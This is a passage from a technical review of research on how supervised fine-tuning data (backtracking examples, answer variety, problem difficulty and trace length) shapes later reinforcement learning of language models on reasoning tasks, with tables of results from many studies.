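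GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted each of the four behaviors. Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than both Llama-3.2-3B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But the models also differ in many other ways, so this was only suggestive evidence.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the missing behaviors before RL, a step they call priming. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve Countdown puzzles using only the behaviors they specified. One set of examples used all four behaviors, one used backtracking alone, and three each combined backtracking with one other behavior. They ran SFT on each set for five epochs over 1,000 examples. After priming with backtracking, Llama improved substantially during RL and could match or exceed Qwen.

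Two control sets contained no reasoning. One had empty traces, and the other had placeholder text as long as the traces in the set with all four behaviors. When primed with either set, Llama reached only about 30% to 35% after RL, roughly the same as without priming. Extra length alone therefore didn't explain the improvement.

In another control, the examples showed all four behaviors but every final answer was wrong. After RL, Llama did as well as it had with correct examples. RL can teach a model which answers are right, but only if the model searches well enough to find some. This result is consistent with Misra and colleagues' finding that a few incorrect sums, which taught only a layout, prepared a model well for RL. However, a wrong answer in Countdown can be a minor flaw, because a trace may contain only valid arithmetic and sensible backtracking but stop before it finds the solution.

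RL kept only some of the behaviors the examples taught. After priming with all four behaviors, Llama backtracked and verified more during RL, but it set fewer subgoals and did less backward chaining. Subgoal setting and backward chaining persisted when the examples had combined them only with backtracking. Whether RL keeps a behavior taught by SFT apparently depends on which other behaviors are available.

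Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors a model shows before RL are a cause of its improvement during RL. The evidence is strong for backtracking on Countdown but weaker for the other three behaviors, because every dataset that taught them also taught backtracking. Counting behaviors also doesn't separate useful checking from copied reflection that doesn't help solve the problem, although the higher scores suggest that much of the counted behavior was useful here.

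Llama's weakness came from its original training, so most of the experiment shows SFT adding a reasoning strategy the model lacked. But SFT harmed Qwen. After SFT on only a thousand examples with no reasoning in their traces, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviors that had previously made RL work.

Llama also benefited from examples of the behaviors outside Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues continued its pretraining on web documents about mathematics, which Qwen-2.5-32B had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. They made two versions of 8.3 million tokens each, one containing the four behaviors and one with few of them. After RL on Countdown, the model trained on the first version performed about as well as Qwen, while the other showed limited improvement.

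### How much backtracking to show

The best amount of backtracking depends on the task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, built traces with a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the last valid decision. They used these traces for SFT and then ran RL. The tasks were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D, in which the model has to work out how a row of cells changes. These are some of the accuracies after RL, in percent:

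| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, Qwen 3B | 90.1 | 86.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| Arc-1D, Llama 3B | 91.5 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 82.6 |
| Countdown, Qwen 3B | 38.9 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 32.4 |
| Countdown, Llama 3B | 37.6 | 63.0 | 48.2 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku, Qwen 3B | 14.4 | 0.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 |
| Sudoku, Llama 3B | 9.6 | 23.4 | 25.2 | 26.9 |

The clearest result is on Countdown, where one backtrack per trace raised the final score by 21 to 31 points compared with none in all three models tested, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three backtracks per trace gave lower scores than none in both Qwen models. On Arc-1D, any backtracking lowered the score.

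Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking in the examples, but three tasks are little evidence for a general rule. On Sudoku, the smaller Qwen model solved no puzzles with one or ten backtracks per example but 28.9% with five, which looks more like unstable training than a steady effect of backtracking. The Sudoku experiments do show that RL can fail badly without suitable SFT. When Cai and colleagues skipped SFT, the reward stalled at 0.1, the bonus for a correctly formatted answer, so the model was solving almost no puzzles.

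Extra backtracking in the training examples can hurt because SFT also teaches the mistakes that precede it. Qin and colleagues studied this with small models (17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku). One kind of model learned from the full record of a search program, including its dead ends. The other learned only from the correct path at the end of each search. At test time, the researchers gave both the same amount of computing, which the first used for one long search and the second for many separate attempts.

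Before RL, separate attempts worked better on Countdown and the long search worked better on Sudoku. On Countdown, many of the search-trained model's mistakes were on puzzles that the program it had copied also got wrong. The model trained on correct paths could find shortcuts, and it solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. Training on a mixture of 32 search methods improved the search-trained model, but it still didn't beat the model trained on correct paths.

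GRPO helped the search-trained model more. That model improved at every level of test-time compute and found effective strategies that its examples had not contained. The model trained on correct paths got better at solving puzzles in one attempt but worse at solving them when given many. Its answers had varied from one attempt to the next, though each trace followed only one approach, and RL removed that variety. A model that copies an inefficient search can therefore look worse after SFT yet be a better starting point for RL.

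### Examples that lower the score before RL

In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a larger reversal of this kind. They added three behaviors to ordinary worked solutions. The first, "reflection", was starting to calculate a quantity too early, recognizing that necessary information was missing, and going back. The other two were breaking calculations into smaller steps and gathering the relevant facts before using them. The smaller calculations appeared in every step, while the other two behaviors appeared with a probability of 10%.

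For comparison, they made another dataset with several solutions per question, which performed the same steps in different orders. That gives variety across attempts, whereas reflection gives variety within a trace. They trained small models on arithmetic problems from two benchmarks, iGSM and PromptBench, and ran GRPO after SFT. The table gives accuracy before and after RL, in percent:

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary solutions | Several orders per question | Added behaviors |
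|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBench, Qwen 1.5B | 13.6, then 37.8 | 18.6, then 34.2 | 2.2, then 55.2 |
| PromptBench, Llama 1B | 12.6, then 27.8 | 9.2, then 25.2 | 6.0, then 47.6 |
| iGSM, Qwen 1.5B | 40.2, then 46.2 | 33.2, then 46.2 | 44.8, then 91.4 |
| iGSM, Qwen 3B | 38.0, then 57.2 | 45.6, then 60.6 | 59.2, then 89.6 |
| iGSM, Llama 1B | 29.6, then 31.0 | 31.0, then 33.6 | 40.4, then 64.6 |

On PromptBench, the added behaviors lowered the score after SFT but led to the best score after RL. A developer who chose among Qwen checkpoints by SFT score would have rejected the one that did best after RL. On iGSM, however, the same method raised accuracy after both SFT and RL, so the drop after SFT isn't inevitable.

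Cen and colleagues measured the 2.2% score from the model's single most likely answer to each problem, but RL samples many answers, so the success rate during RL could differ. If it were also 2.2%, most groups of eight answers would give RL no signal. On iGSM, where Cen and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem before RL, the model with added behaviors had the largest share of problems with both right and wrong answers.

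Fine-tuning on reordered versions of the same steps did little to improve later RL, even though the reordered dataset had four times as many examples for iGSM and twice as many for PromptBench. Solutions count as varied strategies only if one can succeed where another fails, and a calculation that fails in one order will often fail in another.

Exploration can't explain all of the improvement, because two of the added behaviors made the model better at carrying out steps it could already take. When each behavior was tested alone on iGSM, only reflection raised entropy, but every behavior helped the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improve during RL. The Llama model gained little from any single behavior and much more from the combination.

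### Training only on the shortest path

Many SFT datasets, like textbook solutions, leave out failed attempts. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove that this omission can severely impair a simple model. In their setting, the model has to find a target at the end of one of W branches. Each branch is a chain of K sections, with L parallel links across each section. At each point, the base model chooses uniformly at random among all the links there, including the one it just used.

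After reaching a dead end, the model has to go all the way back. At each section on the way, one link leads farther back and L links lead forward, so the model continues its retreat with probability 1/(L + 1). SFT on shortest paths makes every forward move certain, but it leaves the retreat probabilities unchanged because a shortest path never includes a retreat. After SFT, if the model turns forward again while retreating, it goes straight back to the dead end.

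With RL that penalizes long paths, the model learns both to go forward and to keep retreating. The expected number of steps to the target is then proportional to W × K, where W is the number of branches and K is the number of sections. After SFT, it is proportional to W × L^K, where L is the number of links. With 15 branches, 15 sections and 5 links, the RL model needs about 900 steps, and the SFT model needs at least hundreds of billions. The base model needs about 50,000 by the standard formula for random walks, so SFT on perfect examples makes the search far longer than it would be without SFT.

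Wei and Kim also prove that SFT on the RL model's own traces, which include its retreats, brings the number of steps back to the order of W × K, so SFT itself doesn't cause the increase.

They compare SFT and RL from the same base model and don't run one after the other. Their theorem also assumes that RL can average over rollouts of any length, but in practice developers cut off long rollouts. If RL started from the SFT model and had such a limit, nearly all the successful rollouts would be ones that happened to take the right branch first. Those rollouts contain no retreat from a wrong branch for RL to reinforce, so RL would probably not fix the problem.

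In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in real language models. In one task, a 600-million-parameter Qwen model had to find its way through a graph but could see only the moves available from its current position. After SFT on correct paths, it solved 3.8% of the test graphs. It solved 76.5% when its training also included exploring by itself, with a program checking its moves, and further SFT that taught it to return from failed branches.

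The gains were smaller on other tasks. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 65% to 82% on small Sudoku puzzles and from 29% to 50% on Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks. Some of the Sudoku gain came from repeated rounds of exploration and training. A fresh model trained once on the final data reached only 69% or 74%, depending on the exploration method. More training on failed branches improved the model's choice of where to return but usually led it to solve fewer puzzles. Beresnev and colleagues ran no RL, so they didn't test whether RL could have taught the model trained on correct paths to recover.

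SFT can also reduce backtracking in a model that already backtracks. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), the base model backtracked 24.2 times per trace on average, compared with 14.4 times after SFT and 23.9 after RL. The SFT model's traces were nevertheless longer, at 8,361 tokens against 7,148 for the base model, so a long trace is not a sign that a model is trying several approaches.

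*BODHI* (2026) tested backtracking by putting models in dead ends from which they could reach the goal only by undoing their last move. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on a teacher's traces gave backtracking an average probability of 0.7%, while the version trained with RL gave it 15.4%. For the smaller SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 6.5% and 16.9%. These results match the direction of Wei and Kim's theorem, but they don't identify what in the teacher's traces was responsible.

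### Several solutions to one problem

In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) measured variety across attempts, whereas the shortest-path studies all concern variety within a trace. They used tic-tac-toe and three variants, games in which a program can find every optimal move. For SFT, they paired each board position with either one optimal move or all of them, keeping the positions and the total number of examples the same. They then sampled eight moves from each model in each of 200 positions per game and calculated the entropy of its choices.

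If two moves are equally good, a perfect player can choose each half the time, which gives an entropy of 0.69. After SFT on one move per position, Qwen3-8B played more accurately but often chose the same move every time, especially when it wrote out its reasoning first. Much of the variety disappeared early in training, before accuracy was high, and the model lost more variety than the gain in accuracy required. The model trained on all optimal moves kept considerably more variety. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was about as accurate as the model trained on one move, but without reasoning it was often less accurate.

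The reasoning examples in both datasets included an assessment of every legal move and ended with a list of all the optimal ones. A model could therefore consider many options within each trace but always pick the same move. Written reasoning lowered the entropy of the moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, so teaching a model to consider alternatives is evidently not enough to make its attempts vary.

Sha and colleagues show that the number of answers per problem can affect variety across attempts. Their study has no RL stage, so it doesn't show that this variety leads to better models after RL. A player loses nothing by always making the same optimal move, so the lost variety would matter for RL mainly in positions where the favored move is wrong.

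In some cases, SFT increases the number of ways a model can solve a problem. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared published models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters before and after SFT, RL or both. They sampled 256 answers to each of a set of competition mathematics problems, grouped answers with similar text, and counted the groups. SFT increased the number of distinct correct solutions but kept many incorrect ones. RL reduced the number of both, whether it started from a base model or an SFT model. Matsutani and colleagues argue that the usual sequence of SFT followed by RL works because SFT adds correct solutions and RL then removes incorrect ones.

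The evidence that SFT adds strategies is weaker than it appears from the counts. If SFT raises a model's success rate from 10% to 50%, the number of correct answers among 256 samples rises from about 26 to 128, and more answers will usually form more groups. The grouping relies on shared sequences of characters, so two long solutions that use the same method in different words may count as distinct. Matsutani and colleagues also studied published models, so they couldn't control the training data.

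Even so, Matsutani and colleagues' result makes it hard to claim that SFT always narrows a model. Their SFT models were trained on solutions from a strong reasoning model, in most cases with several answers per problem, while Sha and colleagues' narrowest models were trained on a single move per position. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because Matsutani and colleagues saw the same pattern after SFT on a small dataset with one answer per problem. A teacher's long solutions may also introduce methods that the base model rarely used, which a single move can't do. Researchers can use entropy and pass@k to check whether other fine-tuned models have narrowed.

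### Component skills or whole tasks

SFT examples can also vary in which skills they cover. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, compared SFT on whole tasks with SFT on the skills those tasks require. They invented biographies so that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could not already know the answers. Some questions required the model to recall facts from training, others to use facts given in the prompt, and the whole task required both. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, which the model had to recall from training.

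By the usual standard, SFT on full-task examples with complete reasoning produced a much better model than SFT on the two component skills. The full-task model's accuracy was 90% on familiar chains of relationships and 76% on new combinations of familiar relationships, but only 18% on chains that included a relationship absent from the training questions. The component-skill model scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same tests.

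GRPO on the full task changed the models' ranking. Cheng, Yin and colleagues used SFT to train one model on between 10% and 90% of the full-task examples and another on the component skills. They then ran RL on both with the remaining full-task examples. RL greatly improved the component-trained model but hardly changed the one trained on whole tasks. The component-trained model did better on unfamiliar relationships at every split. In further tests, RL produced good results on all three kinds of question only if the model had learned both components.

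When more than 70% of the examples went to SFT, the model given SFT on whole tasks slightly overtook the component-trained one on familiar chains, but it still did poorly on unfamiliar relationships. These runs don't isolate the effect of longer SFT, because every example added to SFT was one fewer for RL. Comparing the two kinds of training is fairer near the 50% split, where both models had about 90,000 question-and-answer examples for SFT and the same examples for RL.

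Cheng, Yin and colleagues conclude that RL can combine skills into new strategies, but only if the model has already learned the component skills. There is also a simpler reason why RL did so little for the model trained on whole tasks. The model already solved most familiar questions, and most of the RL questions were familiar, so many groups of rollouts would have been entirely correct. RL on questions with unfamiliar relationships would have better tested whether SFT on whole tasks had left the model unable to learn new combinations.

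## Experiments that vary difficulty and length

RL can't learn from a problem that the model always solves or never solves, so the difficulty of the training problems might matter as much as the strategies in their solutions. Kang and colleagues list a bias toward simple problems among the flaws in SFT data that can stifle exploration. There is good evidence that SFT datasets have this bias, but much less evidence that it harms later RL.

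### How filtering favors easy problems

Developers often build an SFT set by having a teacher model answer each problem several times and keeping only the correct answers. Suppose the teacher tries two problems ten times each, and its success rate is 90% on one and 5% on the other. On average, it produces nine correct answers to the easy problem and 0.5 to the hard one, so about 95% of the kept answers come from the easy problem.

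Keeping at most one answer per problem reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. All ten attempts at the hard problem fail with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the hard problem is usually missing from the set, while the easy one almost never is. The developer would need 45 attempts at the hard problem for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this skew toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a widely used example set built partly from the MATH competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH has the most problems, but MetaMathQA had no new correct answer for 51.1% of the problems at that level. Only 10.5% of its answers to MATH problems were for that level.

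Their remedy was to keep sampling until the hard problems had enough correct answers. One version of their set aimed for 40 correct answers to every problem. Another set the number in proportion to how often the teacher failed, with up to 192 answers for the hardest problems. The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, but it could solve nearly every problem eventually. The work took about 150 million samples. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after SFT on about 590,000 examples:

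| Base model | Ordinary filtering | Equal number per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained about 4.5 points from the set weighted toward hard problems, and the two stronger ones gained about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. They also tried adding a single correct answer for each missing problem to the ordinary set, but this barely raised MATH scores, so hard problems seem to need many examples each. All these scores come from models after SFT alone.

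In later work, Guha and colleagues considered difficulty when choosing the questions. Keeping the questions that another model rated hardest worked best for code, while keeping those that drew the longest responses worked best for mathematics and science. Compared with random selection, the best method raised average scores by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code.

They also stopped removing wrong answers. On mathematics questions, training on answers that a GPT model had checked gave an average score of 40.0, compared with 41.6 for the same number of answers picked at random. Without the filter, hard problems stay in the training set even when the teacher model fails them, so filtering no longer skews the set toward easier problems. They did not train any of their models further with RL.

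Choosing harder problems doesn't always help, even before RL. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images, tested two filters on its SFT examples, one based on difficulty and one that removed very short examples. Both lowered scores, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety in the answers. The size of the set may also matter, because a filter that only removes examples leaves the model with less to learn from. Guha and colleagues kept every set in their question-selection experiments at 31,600 examples.

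### Short and long examples before RL

From a single dataset, Kang and colleagues selected the shortest examples, the longest, a random sample or a mixture, and ran SFT on each selection for one epoch with the same settings. They then trained every resulting model with RL, using GRPO.

With Llama3-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B, the shortest examples raised scores faster during SFT than random ones did, but the models trained on them scored significantly lower after RL. Kang and colleagues suggest that short examples resemble what the model already writes, which makes them easy to learn but less useful as preparation for RL. Yu, He and colleagues, in their vision-language experiments, had credited a similar resemblance with making SFT less disruptive. Both could be right, since an example that changes a model very little limits both the damage and the learning.

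Sets that gave a higher pass@1 after SFT usually gave a higher one after RL too, so the reversal was an exception. Across all the selections, the rank correlation between pass@1 before and after RL was about 0.7 for both models.

The results for Qwen3-4B were more mixed. Every selection greatly improved the model's score before RL, but most led to a significantly worse score after RL. Only the longest examples and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest improved the final score, and the mixture produced the best Qwen3 model in the paper. Repeated epochs of SFT had harmed this model, so the choice of examples can determine whether SFT helps or hurts it. The mixture's success also suggests that short examples may be harmful only when a model is trained on nothing else.

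Kang and colleagues call the short examples "simpler", but they selected them by length and did not measure how hard the problems were. A trace can be short because the problem is easy, but also because the teacher took a shortcut or didn't check its work. Short traces have less room for verification and backtracking, and Gandhi and colleagues found on Countdown that training on examples of backtracking can greatly improve later RL. The short sets may therefore have failed because they lacked these strategies, regardless of how hard their problems were.

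### Is it length or difficulty?

In *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of difficulty and length. They built pairs of SFT sets with the same number of examples and similar trace lengths but problems of different difficulty. In one pair, an easy example contained several simple sub-questions, while a hard one contained a single problem that combined several mathematical ideas. In the other pair, an easy example put two unrelated easy problems into one prompt, while a hard one contained a single hard problem.

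Training on the easy sets worked about as well as training on the hard ones. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 13.3% after SFT on the multi-part easy problems and 10% after SFT on the hard ones. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% after SFT on either doubled easy problems or single hard ones. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the smaller model's two scores differ by one problem. These results give no sign that easy problems are worse for training, but the difference is too small to show that they are better.

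Shen and colleagues then held difficulty constant and varied length. They trained the larger model separately on four sets of 300 examples, with traces of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 87.6% with the shortest traces to nearly 93% with the longest, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 56.9% to over 63%. The longest set contained about eight times as much text as the shortest, so some of the gain could come from the extra text. A set with eight times as many short examples would have been a useful comparison.

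In their survey, Yu and colleagues discuss this result alongside one by Wu and co-workers, who found that accuracy rises and then falls as traces get longer. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

Shen and colleagues did not include an RL stage, but their work weakens the usual interpretation of the experiments with short examples. If easy problems with long solutions work as well as hard problems, a developer who replaces short examples with hard problems may be fixing the wrong thing.

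It also shows why the limit of about 8,000 tokens in Kang and colleagues' experiments matters. After SFT on traces of 12,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH500 averaged about 4,700 tokens and its wrong answers about 15,700. After SFT on traces of 1,500 tokens, the averages were about 2,100 and 8,200. A limit of 8,000 tokens would cut off far more attempts by the model trained on the longer traces.

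The limit could therefore make training on short examples look better before RL than it is. It could also exaggerate how much RL helps a model trained on long examples, because RL rewards the model for finishing within the limit, which takes no new mathematical skill. But the limit doesn't easily explain why models trained on short examples did worse after RL. It should have worked in their favor, so the true gap may be even larger.

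### Easy problems for SFT, hard problems for RL

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the easier problems for SFT and got better results than with a random division. If SFT on easy problems stifles later RL, this plan should have worked poorly.

They worked with science and general-knowledge questions as well as mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rated every question from 1 to 5 according to how much reasoning it needed. Questions rated 1 to 3 went to SFT, with answers written by a model of the same size, and questions rated 4 or 5 went to GRPO. The model they trained was Qwen3-4B-Base. These are its scores with one of their two datasets, in percent:

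| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | SuperGPQA | BBEH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 8.1 | 27.9 |
| RL only | 62.8 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 37.6 |
| SFT only | 68.6 | 46.8 | 38.4 | 13.5 | 41.8 |
| SFT, then SFT on hard questions | 68.6 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 13.0 | 41.4 |
| SFT, then RL, divided at random | 68.6 | 47.8 | 39.4 | 15.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT on easy questions, RL on hard ones | 68.4 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 16.7 | 43.8 |

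Dividing by difficulty beat the random division by 0.9 points on average. More than half of that came from GPQA-Diamond, where the gain was 2.2 points, or about four of its 198 questions. With the other dataset, the same recipe averaged 39.6, against 37.7 for SFT alone and 32.6 for RL alone, but there was no random division to compare it with.

So the advantage over a random division is small and rests on one dataset. Still, there is no sign of the loss that the claim about easy problems predicts. SFT did narrow the model, which started RL with an entropy of about 0.30, compared with about 2.0 for the base model. But RL still improved it, and by the end of training its entropy was higher than that of the model that had skipped SFT.

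Hu, Wang and colleagues also ran RL on each difficulty level separately. When RL started from the fine-tuned model, GPQA-Diamond scores gradually declined unless the RL questions were rated 4 or 5 for difficulty, whereas scores slowly rose when RL started from the base model. In related work they cite, Pikus and co-workers found that GRPO on the 10% of examples the base model failed most often brought gains of up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. Both findings concern the difficulty of the RL problems, so part of the easy-then-hard recipe's advantage may come from better RL problems and have little to do with SFT.

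Dividing the questions by difficulty also largely divided them by subject. Mathematics made up about 78% of the questions rated 4 and 96% of those rated 5, while the lower ratings covered subjects such as history, biology and business. SFT may have worked well on the easier questions because they mostly tested knowledge, which a model can copy from a teacher more easily than it can discover by trial and error. The experiment also did not include the opposite arrangement, with hard questions for SFT and easy ones for RL.

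The recipe can fail on other tasks. *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026) trained a model to turn written descriptions of resource-allocation problems into working optimization programs. After SFT on problems with at most two variables, one copy of the model moved on to harder problems with GRPO and another with more SFT. The RL copy improved but ended at 28.6%, against 37.5% for the SFT copy. RL also added little to other SFT checkpoints on this task, improving only three of eight, and only slightly, so the result may not mean that easy SFT was poor preparation for RL.

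Putting hard problems into SFT doesn't guarantee a good start for RL either. *POPE* (2026) describes a method that helps a model with hard problems during RL by giving it the beginning of a reference solution. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a model on correct solutions built from similar beginnings and then ran RL. The fine-tuned model's entropy collapsed and stayed low, and it solved fewer of the hard problems than the model trained with their method. Its SFT examples were not skewed toward easy problems, so such a skew can't explain why it explored so little.

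### Difficulty depends on the model

A fixed rating doesn't show which problems are hard for a particular model. Hu, Wang and colleagues use a rating scale whose example of a question that needs the deepest reasoning is proving that the halting problem is undecidable. The proof appears in many textbooks, so a model may simply remember it. A question about an obscure chemical compound would get the lowest rating because it takes a single step, but a small model might never answer it correctly.

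Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, shows how much the same problems can differ in difficulty from one checkpoint to the next. The task was to apply a sequence of two to four operations to a five-digit string. One operation moved the digits one place to the left, and the other added three to the first digit. Qu first taught three small models each operation separately, until they performed both almost perfectly, and then gave copies of each model 0, 100 or 300 SFT examples of the operations in combination. Every copy then went through the same GRPO training. These are the pass@1 scores on new combinations before and after RL:

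| Combined examples in SFT | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000, then 0.000 | 0.000, then 0.476 | 0.000, then 0.000 |
| 100 | 0.064, then 0.452 | 0.548, then 0.979 | 0.046, then 0.311 |
| 300 | 0.751, then 0.988 | 0.960, then 0.989 | 0.192, then 0.868 |

Without combined examples, the problems were too hard for both Qwen models, and RL did not help. After 100 examples, the problems were hard but sometimes solvable, and RL helped a great deal. After 300 examples, Gemma solved nearly all of them and had little room to improve, while Qwen2.5 made its largest improvement. RL worked for Gemma even without combined examples, apparently because Gemma could already solve a few training problems. Before RL, it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts.

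Developers can measure this kind of difficulty by sampling from the model they are about to train. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many keep only the RL problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. For a problem at either end of that range, 83% of groups of eight rollouts contain both right and wrong answers. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that uses a weaker model to remove the easiest problems, then tests the rest on the model to be trained and drops those it never solves or solves too often.

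Developers should measure a problem's difficulty after SFT. If the base model solves a problem 30% of the time, about 94% of its groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect ones. If SFT raises the success rate to 95%, only 34% do. A problem that suited the base model would then be a poor choice for the model that enters RL. As with the latest checkpoints in the card game, apparent damage from SFT may only mean that the RL problems have become too easy.

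How hard a problem is during SFT also depends on the model, because a small model may be unable to follow a strong teacher's solution. *Learning What to Learn* (2026) scores each step of a teacher's solution by how large a logical jump it makes and how hard it is for the small model to reproduce. For hard problems, it then adapts the solutions before using them for SFT. This is nearly the opposite of reserving hard problems for RL, and a direct comparison would be useful.

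### How well the claim holds up

The claim that easy problems in SFT harm later RL has weaker support than the claims about overfitting and lost exploration. Lin et al. showed that a model had memorized a specific rule, though not that the rule survives RL, and several teams got worse results from the same RL after longer SFT. For easy problems, Tong et al. and Guha et al. varied difficulty but ran no RL, while Kang et al. ran RL but varied length instead of difficulty. Hu, Wang et al. varied difficulty and ran RL, and their results are evidence against the claim.

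In a fair test, researchers would rank problems in a single subject by how often the current model solves them, then use the same teacher to write all the solutions. They could match the length of easy and hard examples by joining easy problems, as Shen and colleagues did. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on each set and run the same RL on both, with a length limit that allows long answers. If the copy trained on easy problems still performed worse after RL, difficulty would be the likely cause.

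## What measurements of a fine-tuned model reveal

Running RL on every checkpoint to find the best one takes a lot of compute. Each of Kang and colleagues' runs took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs. Developers could skip most of those runs if they could predict the results from measurements of the checkpoints. Researchers have tried using the variety of a checkpoint's answers, the change in its weights, its loss on unseen examples and its pass@k.

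### Variety as SFT gets longer

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned small models for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems. At several points during training, they sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from Gemma-2-2B. They counted the distinct final answers and the distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, and used a separate model to estimate how similar the solutions were in meaning.

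Variety fell on all three measures as SFT went on. The count of operations is the most informative, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. Late in SFT, Gemma put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

Pass@1 kept rising during SFT, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. The model increasingly solved a given problem either nearly always or nearly never. This increased V, the variance of the success rate across problems, and a higher V reduces GRPO's average signal.

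Dang and colleagues prove an upper limit on pass@k that falls as V rises. For k = 2 the limit is exact:

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − p̄)² − V

Here p̄ is the average success rate, or pass@1. Subtracting it from both sides gives

pass@2 − pass@1 = p̄(1 − p̄) − V

Multiplied by (g − 1)/g, the right-hand side is the average reward variance within a group of g rollouts. A developer can therefore estimate GRPO's signal from the gap between two ordinary scores. In the earlier example, two checkpoints both average 50%. The gap is 0.25 for the one with the same success rate on every problem, but only 0.01 for the one that nearly always solves half the problems and almost never solves the rest. The developer has to measure the gap on the RL problems, since a test set may differ from them in difficulty.

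The narrowing also made repeated attempts less useful. With ordinary sampling, Gemma's best pass@2 on GSM8K was 0.57. Using its two most likely distinct answers instead would have raised this to 0.76. The correct answer was often the second most likely, but repeated sampling kept returning the most likely one. RL rollouts come from the same kind of sampling. A higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, restored some variety but lowered average accuracy.

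When Dang and colleagues ran GRPO on SFT checkpoints, the last one improved more slowly than an earlier one chosen for its high pass@4. They attribute this to the last checkpoint's narrower range of solutions. That is plausible, but the extra SFT could also have slowed improvement by changing the model in other ways.

The effect was milder in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned for five epochs on 114,000 examples with answers from DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, variety fell again, but pass@16 and pass@32 never dropped, though they rose more slowly from about the third epoch. The model, examples and test all differed from those in the Gemma experiment, so it isn't clear which of them made the difference.

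### Lost variety or fewer mistakes?

A drop in variety can be a sign of improvement. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will repeat itself more. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tried to separate this effect from other losses of variety. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For six tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the measurement on the correct answers alone. If the correct answers also become more alike, fewer mistakes can't fully explain the drop in variety.

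The result depended heavily on the task. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 57% to 64% of the lost variety in mathematics and 83% in a test of following precise instructions. In programming, it accounted for 38% on the MBPP problem set and less than 10% on HumanEval. A fall in variety on HumanEval may therefore come mostly from the model writing fewer incorrect programs.

Olmo 3's makers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so Karouzos and colleagues could also locate the loss. The "Think" models learned from reasoning traces by two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The "Instruct" models learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. The "RL-Zero" models had RL alone. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15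 tasks:

| Models | SFT | Preference training | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT was the largest single source of lost variety in both lines that used it. But the Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model that had already lost 62%, and it restored about 40% of what the first round of SFT had removed. Like Matsutani and colleagues' results, this recovery counts against the idea that SFT always narrows a model. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety but was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

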